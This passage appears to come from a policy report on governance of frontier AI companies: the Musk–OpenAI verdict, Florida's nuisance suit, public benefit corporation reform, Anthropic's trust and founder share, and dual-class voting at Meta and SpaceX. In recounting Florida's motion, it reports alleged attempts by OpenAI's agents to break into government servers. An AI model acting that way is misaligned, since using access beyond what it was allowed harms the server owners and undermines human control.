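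The trial lasted three weeks and ended on May 18, 2026. The nine jurors in Oakland, California, took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to Field's *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (2026), the time limit barred two claims, and a third also failed. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

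The Decoder reported, based on the verdict form, that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, so neither side can cite the verdict on that point.

Anyone trying to enforce a company's mission will have trouble suing in time. A company can drift from its purpose over several years, through funding rounds and new subsidiaries, and no single step may look serious enough to justify a lawsuit. A judge can reasonably expect a co-founder such as Musk to notice early. Outsiders have a better excuse for suing late, since they took a year to discover a one-page change at xAI, but a judge may not accept it.

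The plaintiff's motive is another difficulty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. The accusation is plausible, though it doesn't show that Musk's claims were false. But someone who controls one developer could use this kind of suit to remove the head of a rival, which would concentrate power further.

Even so, the trial revealed information that no annual report had, including Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed releases and Brockman's private diary. Two weeks after the verdict, Florida quoted the diary in its own lawsuit, including the line "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit."

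### Florida asks a judge to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Altman, the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and three related companies on June 1, 2026. Four of the complaint's ten counts fall under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

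None of the ten counts uses charity law or the PBC statute, under which Uthmeier would have had no standing. Instead, the complaint lists OpenAI's claim that safety is core to its mission among the company's deceptive statements to consumers. Under this theory, a public benefit promise is advertising, and any state whose consumers saw it can sue if it was false. The theory would work equally well against a company that made claims about its safety but had never become a PBC, though not against one that made no promises.

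OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions because the complaint mentions a federal children's privacy law. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and in July Florida asked her to send it back to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court concluded that it lacked jurisdiction, and by September 10 the suit was being returned to the circuit court in Highlands County, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

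On September 28 Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations, and restrict its human-like manner, including its use of the first person (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

Florida's legal basis for stopping development is public nuisance, which its complaint defines as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. States have long used nuisance law to shut down things that endanger people nearby. In his motion, quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), Uthmeier calls OpenAI the greatest public nuisance that humans have ever created. He cites as evidence the Hugging Face intrusion and attempts by OpenAI's agents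 to get into Australian and US government servers. He also quotes OpenAI's own people, including Paul Christiano, on the danger of losing control of AI. He argues that by publicly calling for outside limits, they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast."

This argument is clever, but executives who ask for a law that binds every developer have not agreed to an order that binds only their own company. Uthmeier also has to persuade a judge that a danger still largely in the future is a nuisance in Florida now, and he concedes in his motion that no OpenAI agent has yet shut down a power grid.

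The court had not ruled by mid-November, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). If it grants the request, a county judge will restrict the training of models that people use worldwide. The order would go further than anything in PBC law because it would also cover models that OpenAI never releases.

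It would also raise the problem of state capture. The motion asks for guardrails approved by a third party, so much would depend on who chose that party and what it could demand. An official could offer to accept a friendlier reviewer in exchange for a favor from OpenAI. There is no sign in the public reports that Uthmeier plans this. But his requests already range from the training of frontier models to whether a chatbot may call itself "I," and nuisance law is loose enough that another attorney general could make very different ones.

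### Repairing the law

The most direct fix would be to let more people sue. Delaware could give its attorney general the same standing over PBCs that she has over charities. OpenAI's 2025 concessions suggest that this would work, since she and California's attorney general obtained them by threatening to use their standing over charities.

However, the duty to balance is so vague that an attorney general could accuse a board of breaching it over almost any decision. For example, an attorney general who wanted a developer to help police identify protesters could argue that the developer's refusal harmed the people of the state. A legislature could reduce this risk by limiting such suits to the benefit named in the charter and by requiring a judge to approve every settlement in public. The judge might then question a settlement unrelated to the claim, such as a promise about jobs in a safety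 case.

Letting beneficiaries sue would avoid dependence on one official, but the beneficiaries are hard to identify. If a company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, everyone qualifies, including its competitors. A more modest change would extend the $2 million threshold to private companies, using the price from the latest funding round. At OpenAI's valuation, this would cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 8,500. It would also leave enforcement to people with some connection to the company, though they would still have little financial reason to sue.

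Independent audits would give any plaintiff better evidence. An auditor who could inspect internal use of the models might also find an executive using one for private ends, which a stockholder would not learn from a biennial statement. But Nevada law already called for an outside assessment and a public report from xAI, and apparently nothing happened when no report appeared. An audit requirement therefore needs a penalty for missing the deadline, and someone other than the chief executive should choose the auditor.

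A law restricting when companies can drop public benefit status would address the rest of xAI's case. Restoring Delaware's two-thirds vote would not stop a founder who holds enough votes himself, as Musk does at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A separate vote of the other stockholders would not help much either, because most of them bought shares to make money and might be glad to drop the public benefit commitment. The restriction would have to depend on someone with no shares, such as a court or a nonprofit. At a minimum, the law could require several weeks' public notice before a company drops the status. This would burden companies very little, and it would have made xAI's change public before it took effect. A Delaware restriction would also need to cover companies that drop the status by reincorporating in another state.

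The most ambitious reform would require all frontier AI developers to be PBCs, which would extend the form to Meta, Google and SpaceX. Under the present statute this would achieve little, because the founders could write a purpose as broad as xAI's was, and their directors would owe a duty that hardly anyone could enforce. Directors who held back a dangerous model would be somewhat safer from stockholders' suits, but ordinary corporate law already gives boards wide discretion over such decisions. A mandate would achieve more if the legislature wrote the benefit itself, for example a duty not to let any person or faction use the company's models to gain power unlawfully.

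Critics of duties to balance profit against other interests have long objected that they leave directors accountable to no one. If profit is the only goal, stockholders can see when a board is failing and replace it. If directors may also cite the interests of customers, employees and humanity, they can justify nearly anything, including whatever suits the person who controls them. A founder who wanted to give a political ally private use of a powerful model could call it a service to national security. Delaware's statute is open to this objection because it lists three interests without ranking them and excuses directors who choose badly among them.

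The usual reply is that the objection applies to vague duties that nobody enforces, and that a legislature can write a better one. Courts already hold trustees of charities to purposes other than profit. A law could rank the interests for certain decisions, as OpenAI's charter does on safety and security, and name someone outside the company to enforce the ranking. This answers the objection for a narrow rule, such as a ban on one executive secretly using a model, because a court can establish whether the secret use happened. It is a weaker answer for a decision to release a model, because honest directors can disagree about what is safest, which makes a dishonest director hard to identify.

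## Anthropic's trust and its founders' majority of votes

Few people can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so it matters a lot who chooses them. At Anthropic, a trust chooses four directors and the founders choose the other three, so one director's vote could decide a dispute between the trust and the founders over a dangerous model.

### The trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which is run to achieve a goal rather than, like most trusts, to benefit particular people. The trustees' job is to hold the company to its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

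The trust holds one Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased this power in. At first the trust could elect only one of five directors. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) had just reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The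 fifth seat was empty. Anthropic had earlier introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, as a trustee, but he was no longer one.

In its securities filing, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested." When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) said that they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. A trustee who wants to hold back a profitable model therefore has no shares that might fall in value. But trustees can have other interests. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund that can give money to nonprofits, and a trustee might work for an organization seeking a grant.

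It is harder to establish who can change the trust. Shortly before the listing, the Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque and noted that its terms were undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz republished as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, who writes on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the company's September charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's unpublished agreement.

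*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter that did set thresholds. Holders of 85% of the votes could modify the trust, and so could separate large majorities of several kinds of stock acting together. Changing the charter for this purpose also required approval from three-quarters of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree.

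Some of those thresholds counted preferred stock, which investors normally exchange for common stock when a company lists, so Anthropic has probably replaced them. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that outside investors no longer have to agree. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust agreement also lets the company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. This makes the trustees accountable, but partly to the company they are supposed to check.

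### The founders' share

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in its November offering, at $83 each. The listed company has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
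| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The seven co-founders own the company that holds the Class F share. Ben Mann is not one of the seven, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

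The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. They don't need these shares for a majority, and Lichtenberg points out that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote.

The founders decide how the Class F share votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the matter. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Until then, departures would concentrate control in the founders who stay. If a majority of the remaining founders still decided the vote when only three were left, two people could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than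 $1 trillion.

Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

### The fourth seat

The trust has less control over one of its four seats. When it nominates someone to this "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. This comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it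 a "controlled company."

The trust can therefore fill three seats on its own, the same number as the founders. Employees could decide the fourth seat, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

With an employee vote, staff could refuse one of the appointments if someone bribed or threatened the trustees into appointing a pliable majority. But executives decide whom to hire and dismiss, so if AI models take over most of the work, the voters might be a few hundred people whom the founders chose to keep.

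### If the trust's directors want to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that is unusually good at hacking. The directors the trust elected want to test it for three more months, but the founders want to release it now.

The founders start with an advantage because they run the company. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Kevin Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring release decisions to go to the board. Without one, Amodei could approve a release himself and tell the directors afterward. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October, both its members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, held seats that the trust fills. But KSL's account of the filing does not mention that the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's committee can.

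The trust's directors might bring the question to the board in time. On a full board they would win by four votes to three and could order Amodei to wait. But Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October. Without a replacement, the trust's three remaining directors would face Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. If Razavi sided with the founders, the vote would be tied, the order to delay would fail, and the executives could go ahead.

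Even a tied board vote might formally go the founders' way. loops noted that under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule, Amodei, as chief executive, could cast the deciding vote for his own release.

If the board ordered a delay and Amodei ignored it, the directors could dismiss him as chief executive. They couldn't keep him off the board, because the founders' votes would return him to one of the three seats the trust doesn't control. They would also risk a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced after firing Sam Altman in 2023, because many of Anthropic's staff joined the company to work for Amodei.

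The founders can't remove the trust's directors in a general shareholder vote. Their best move would be to win over the director in the designated seat, which would give them four votes to three. The trust could try to remove that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and call the employee vote. Even if the employees backed the trust, the model might be public by then.

The trustees never vote on the model. Before the listing, the charter entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers is not a transfer. The trustees could respond to a notice only through their directors.

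### If outside shareholders oppose a release

Suppose the founders want to release a model and outside shareholders object because they expect an accident and years of lawsuits. Shareholders don't normally vote on products. They could propose a resolution or try to replace directors, but the founders' 50.1% of the votes would outweigh all the others combined. Anthropic told buyers in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

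Amazon and Google would own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the listing, but would have more influence as suppliers of computing power than through their non-voting shares. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

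A shareholder who sued would probably lose if the directors had studied the risk before approving the release. Selling the shares would lower their price but would not stop the release.

That leaves the trust's directors, who could block the release if all four seats were full and all four agreed. They must consider shareholders' finances as well as the public benefit, so they might listen to a warning about lawsuits. If they didn't block the release, the founders would get their way, unless the founders disagreed among themselves when the other three seats came up for election. The Class F share would then follow the Class A vote, and the objecting shareholders could choose those three directors.

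### Criticisms and the case for the design

Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals," Stokel-Walker reports. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Since trustees choose their successors, either effect could last long after the founders leave.

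The empty board seat is a more concrete problem. The trust let its majority on the board lapse for at least five months while Anthropic prepared for one of the largest stock offerings ever. The trustees may have been searching carefully for the right person, but they don't seem to have expected a serious disagreement with the founders in the meantime.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in October had expertise in global health, economics, national security and physics. People with that experience can tell when an executive is dodging a question, but would probably rely on Anthropic's own staff to judge whether a model was dangerous.

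On the other hand, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, though it also concentrates authority in a small group. In a draft of the filing seen by Reuters, Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

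A better argument is that the design makes Anthropic very hard to capture from outside. An investor who bought every Class A share still could not elect any directors while the founders stayed united. A government could not frighten shareholders into replacing the board to make the company drop its limits on military use, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share.

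The design protects much less against the founders, who run the company day to day and need only one more director to control the board.

Anthropic (2026) has promised to publish a Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 edition ends with a commentary from the trust. Trustees who thought the founders were hiding something could say so in that commentary, although Anthropic publishes the report.

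### What a law could copy

A legislature could require frontier AI developers to reserve board seats for directors chosen by people with no financial interest in the company, counting grants and consulting fees as well as shares. It could also require companies to notify the people who choose these directors before transferring a powerful model.

A law could easily fix two weaknesses in Anthropic's version. It could set a deadline for filling vacancies and let a court fill any seat left empty too long. It could also require a board vote before the company releases its most capable models. Under those rules, the directors who wanted three more months of testing would win unless one of the four changed sides.

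Other features depend on the founders' consent. Anthropic's founders accepted a trust that elects most of the board and a special share that will expire, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have not let anyone else elect most of their boards, and they would fight a law that required it. The trustees also need the founders to keep them informed and not to rally the employees against them. A statute could abolish the founders' and employees' power to overrule the trust, but then it would be harder to stop trustees who had fallen under someone's control.

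The choice of the first trustees is the hardest part to write into law. If founders could choose them, Musk could fill a trust over xAI with his allies. If the president or a governor chose them, the government could gain a majority of the board through them. As one compromise, the company could nominate candidates, and a court would reject any with close ties to the founders or the government. The trustees could then choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do, so that no later administration could appoint them.

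## Founder voting control and the failed federal rule on equal voting

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have never had to share control with a body like Anthropic's trust. Both companies have dual-class shares, in which one class carries more votes than another, and each man holds more than 90% of his company's high-vote class. Federal law does not limit such arrangements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a partial limit in 1988, but a court struck it down in 1990.

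### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own more than about 9.1% of the shares control the outcome of a vote. Owning a fraction f of the shares gives them 10f votes against everyone else's 1 − f, so they have a majority when f is more than 1/11. If each founder share carries k votes, the threshold is 1/(k + 1). At twenty votes per share, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

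Non-voting shares lower the threshold further, because a company can sell them to raise money without giving the buyers any say. If a fraction n of all shares has no votes, the founders need only (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the total.

| Votes per founder share | Stake needed if all shares vote | Stake needed if half the shares have no votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

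A founder just above the lowest of these thresholds would control the company but bear only about $2.40 of every $100 its shareholders lose.

### Meta and SpaceX

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of those shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), he owns only about 13.5% of the company. He could sell nearly a third of his stake and still hold a majority of the votes.

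Some shareholders want to end Meta's dual-class structure. One proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Meta's board opposed a proposal on the dual-class structure in 2026, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. That proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support, because he had about 66% of the votes present at the May meeting, based on the attendance that Meta (2026) reported.

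SpaceX also has Class B shares with ten votes each. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an updated version of its prospectus, projected that Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the stock if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer. SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had. By June 30, both percentages were slightly higher.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion SpaceX shares that he hasn't earned yet. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Without the unearned shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

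SpaceX's charter also protects Musk in two ways that don't depend on his share of the total vote. First, the Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the board for as long as any Class B share exists. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so Musk could keep electing the board's majority with slightly more than that number, about 3.6% of the company. He would need even fewer if the other holders sold, because most sales convert Class B shares into one-vote shares.

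Second, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported that the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials complained in a letter that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision uncommon. He said boards can usually fire the chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. If SpaceX's other directors discovered that Musk was secretly using xAI's models to help a political ally, they could not dismiss him even if they all agreed.

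SpaceX can also issue up to 10 billion non-voting shares. If it issued them all to other people, Musk's stake would fall to about 26%, but his voting power would not change.

### The SEC's rule and the court that struck it down

In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The New York Stock Exchange had long required listed companies to give each common share one vote, but it was reluctant to enforce this requirement against General Motors. In 1986 the exchange asked the SEC for permission to relax the requirement. The SEC responded by adopting Rule 19c-4 in July 1988.

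The rule barred exchanges from listing a company that took any action to nullify, restrict or disproportionately reduce the votes of its existing common shareholders. It applied even if the shareholders had approved the change. The SEC thought a fair vote could still produce a harmful result, because each small shareholder has too little at stake to organize against a bad plan.

Rule 19c-4 would not have stopped Zuckerberg or Musk from taking control as they did. It protected existing common stockholders, but a company could still go public with two classes of stock with unequal votes, since buyers would know the voting terms. Google, Meta and SpaceX all went public this way.

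The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in June 1990. The decision, *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990), depended on what Congress had authorized the SEC to do. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC change an exchange's rules to further the act's purposes, so the judges had to decide what those purposes were.

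The SEC's best argument relied on the act's provisions on proxies, which let shareholders vote without attending a meeting. A 1934 House report had called fair corporate suffrage an important right. The judges replied that a law's purpose can be read as broadly as anyone likes unless a court also looks at the means Congress chose to achieve it. For proxies, Congress had mainly chosen disclosure, so that shareholders would get honest information and decide for themselves, whereas Rule 19c-4 overrode their decision. The judges accepted the SEC's findings about small shareholders, but wrote that if the agency believed informed voting didn't work, it "must turn to Congress."

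The judges also worried about where the SEC's power would end. States had traditionally regulated the number of independent directors and the shareholder approval needed for a merger, which also affect shareholders. When the judges asked which state corporate laws had nothing to do with fair suffrage, the SEC's lawyer conceded only that going further "would present more difficult situations." On that theory, the SEC could write a national corporate law and enforce it by barring companies that didn't comply from the stock market.

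The SEC's fallback arguments relied on its duty to protect investors and the public interest and on a 1975 amendment about fair competition among exchanges. The judges read both provisions as covering how exchanges and securities markets operate, not how listed companies distribute power among shareholders. They did not decide whether unequal voting was good policy or whether another statute might have supported the rule.

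### What Congress, the SEC and the exchanges could do now

Congress could pass the equal-voting rule that the SEC could not. In 2002, it directed the SEC to have exchanges require listed companies to have independent audit committees, one of the subjects the judges had thought the SEC might try to control. As a result, SpaceX must have an independent audit committee even though Musk's control exempts it from other Nasdaq rules on independent directors. Congress could likewise bar exchanges from listing a frontier AI developer whose founder has permanent extra votes, or one without a safety committee.

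A listing rule would not apply to OpenAI while it remains private, and a founder could avoid the rule by never taking the company public. Congress would need another tool for private companies, such as a federal charter.

The SEC has less legal room to require equal voting than it had in 1990. The judges then assumed that they should defer to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they still ruled against it. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Kirshner (2013) had already observed that courts were holding the SEC more closely to the text of its statutes. But the SEC can still require disclosure, and it could probably make companies report votes separately for each class of shares. Meta's board opposed a shareholder proposal for such reporting in 2026. The reports would show how often Zuckerberg overrules the other shareholders, but they wouldn't prevent him from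 doing it.

The exchanges can write voting rules themselves. In 1994, with the SEC's encouragement, the main American exchanges adopted a policy much like Rule 19c-4. It still protects existing shareholders while permitting dual-class listings. The D.C. Circuit had noted the SEC's use of informal encouragement in a footnote, citing a scholar who called it "regulation by raised eyebrow." This method is convenient, but it lets officials influence companies without a statute or a public decision that anyone can challenge. An administration that wanted a favor from an AI developer could use it too.

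Exchanges also compete for listings, so neither the New York Stock Exchange nor Nasdaq wants to be the only one to turn away a company like SpaceX. Ambitious listing rules are legally risky too. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rules because the rules did not serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A company could make the same argument against an exchange's rule on AI safety.

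### Expiry dates, caps and equal votes

The most common proposal in the United States is to make founders' extra votes expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX in a letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), for a single class of shares or, failing that, an end to the extra votes within a reasonable time. The council has petitioned both main U.S. stock exchanges to require that extra votes expire within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. It has also drafted a federal bill that would do the same.

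Other countries combine expiry dates with caps on votes per share, or with equal votes on certain matters. The limits are in listing rules in Britain and Hong Kong, while India's come from its securities regulator. The European Union's 2024 directive covers growth markets and similar trading venues, but not the main exchanges. It gave member states until December 2026 to write it into national law.

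| | Cap on votes | Expiry | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | None | None | None required |
| EU, 2024 | A cap, or limits on using the extra votes for major decisions | Each country may choose | Each country may choose |
| UK, 2024 | None | Ten years for most institutional holders, none for founders | Some matters, such as delisting |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | 10 to 1 | When the holder dies or leaves the board | Independent directors, auditors, charter changes |
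| India, 2019 | 10 to 1 | Five years, extendable once by five | Independent directors, auditors, charter changes |

A cap of ten votes per share would change nothing at Meta or SpaceX, because both already use that ratio. With a cap of two, Zuckerberg's voting power would fall to about 24%, but Musk's would still be about 60%.

Even one vote per share might leave Musk in control. He would have about 46% of the votes, and many small shareholders don't vote. If the other SpaceX shareholders turned out at the same rate as Meta's Class A holders did in May, about 80%, Musk would have nearly 52% of the votes cast. To prevent this, a legislature would also have to stop him from voting the shares he hasn't earned and ban separate class elections, which would otherwise let him choose most of the board. A cap on votes per share would need special wording to cover the single share that gives Anthropic's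 founders their majority.

An expiry date is simpler, but seven years is a long time in AI. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so Musk would keep his extra votes until June 2033. If automation makes capture much easier before then, the votes will expire too late. A legislature could choose a shorter period for frontier AI developers, or end the extra votes when a company's models reach a set level of capability. The second option would give the founder a reason to hide how capable the models were.

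A requirement of one vote per share on certain matters could take effect immediately. Under rules like Hong Kong's, Meta's other shareholders could elect its independent directors without being outvoted by Zuckerberg. A law could also require equal voting on whether to remove a chief executive for misconduct, which would override the most unusual clause in SpaceX's charter.

The advantage of all these limits over government vetoes and appointments is that officials have little to decide, since they only count votes or years. A president could not easily use an expiry date to extract a favor from a developer unless the statute let someone grant exemptions.

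### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known argument for expiry dates in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder's vision may justify extra votes when a company goes public. But markets change and founders age, so a founder who was the best person to run the company at 30 may be a poor choice at 60. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the losses from their mistakes.

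Founders rarely give up control voluntarily, even when the company would benefit. Suppose ending the extra votes would make a company worth $10 billion more. A founder with 10% of the stock would gain $1 billion, but would still refuse if he valued control more than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want the extra votes to expire after a fixed period, perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to keep them.

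Most of the evidence on company values supports critics of unequal voting rights. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1994 to 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits and less when insiders had more votes. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but on average that premium disappeared within six to nine years.

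Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported similar results in 2018 from 157 dual-class companies that had gone public over about 15 years. Soon after listing, companies with permanent extra votes were worth about as much as those with expiry dates. Seven or more years after listing, the first group traded at a significant discount to the second. This comparison is especially relevant to a law on expiry dates, although founders who agree to one may differ from other founders in ways that also affect the share price.

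However, the index company MSCI found that stocks with unequal voting rights outperformed the overall market between 2007 and 2017. A few very successful technology companies can produce that result even if the typical dual-class company does worse.

None of these studies measured safety. A company's shares might rise if it released a dangerous model before its rivals and fall if it waited. The research is a good reason to doubt that founders stay the best managers forever, but it is weak evidence about whether they handle powerful AI more responsibly than other shareholders would.

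### Could a founder protect safety from investors?

Defenders of dual-class shares think critics misunderstand the danger of separating votes from ownership. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) and co-author Jeffrey Sonnenfeld discuss Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book on the corporation is a founding text for the critics. They argue that Berle and Means feared companies with thousands of scattered shareholders, where a hired manager with no stock could do as he liked. Tian and Sonnenfeld think a founder with a large stake and most of the votes prevents that, and they cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Google's founders as successful examples.

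The same argument gives founder control a real advantage at AI companies, because a founder with a majority of the votes can hold back a profitable model and nobody else can replace the board to force its release. Zuckerberg, who has such control at Meta, put 18% of its 2025 costs, about $21 billion, into Reality Labs, a virtual-reality division that investors had criticized for years. He could spend as much on safety, or give up as much revenue by delaying a release.

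But a founder with voting control could also cut safety testing, and shareholders who feared an accident could not stop him. xAI gave up its public benefit status while Musk controlled it, and the public record shows no sign that outside investors had demanded the change. Whether founder control helps safety depends on the founder, whom lawmakers can't choose.

The defense also doesn't justify all the control Musk has. A founder needs enough votes to keep investors from replacing the board, but he doesn't need to keep those votes forever or have a clause that stops his own board from firing him.

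Investors and founders also pose different risks. Investors mostly want the share price to rise, which could make them push for a reckless release, but thousands of them are unlikely to agree on a plot to seize power. A founder might want political power and could give the orders alone. A founder's extra votes therefore add more to the risk of capture than to the risk of a rushed release. Equal votes are also risky because they would give more influence to a few large fund managers, whom a government could pressure.

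### When shareholders sue instead

Some investors have a financial reason to care about harm outside the company. BlackRock's funds own stock in most large listed companies, so they would lose money if an AI accident damaged the whole economy, even if one developer profited. But at Meta, BlackRock holds 7.2% of the Class A shares and only 2.8% of the votes.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, tried to turn this interest into a legal duty. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, he argued that Meta's directors had breached their duties by maximizing Meta's value while harming the economy his other investments depended on. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in April 2024. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other investments. Directors may consider wider harm if it also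 affects the company's long-term value, but a shareholder can't sue them for putting the company ahead of the rest of the market.

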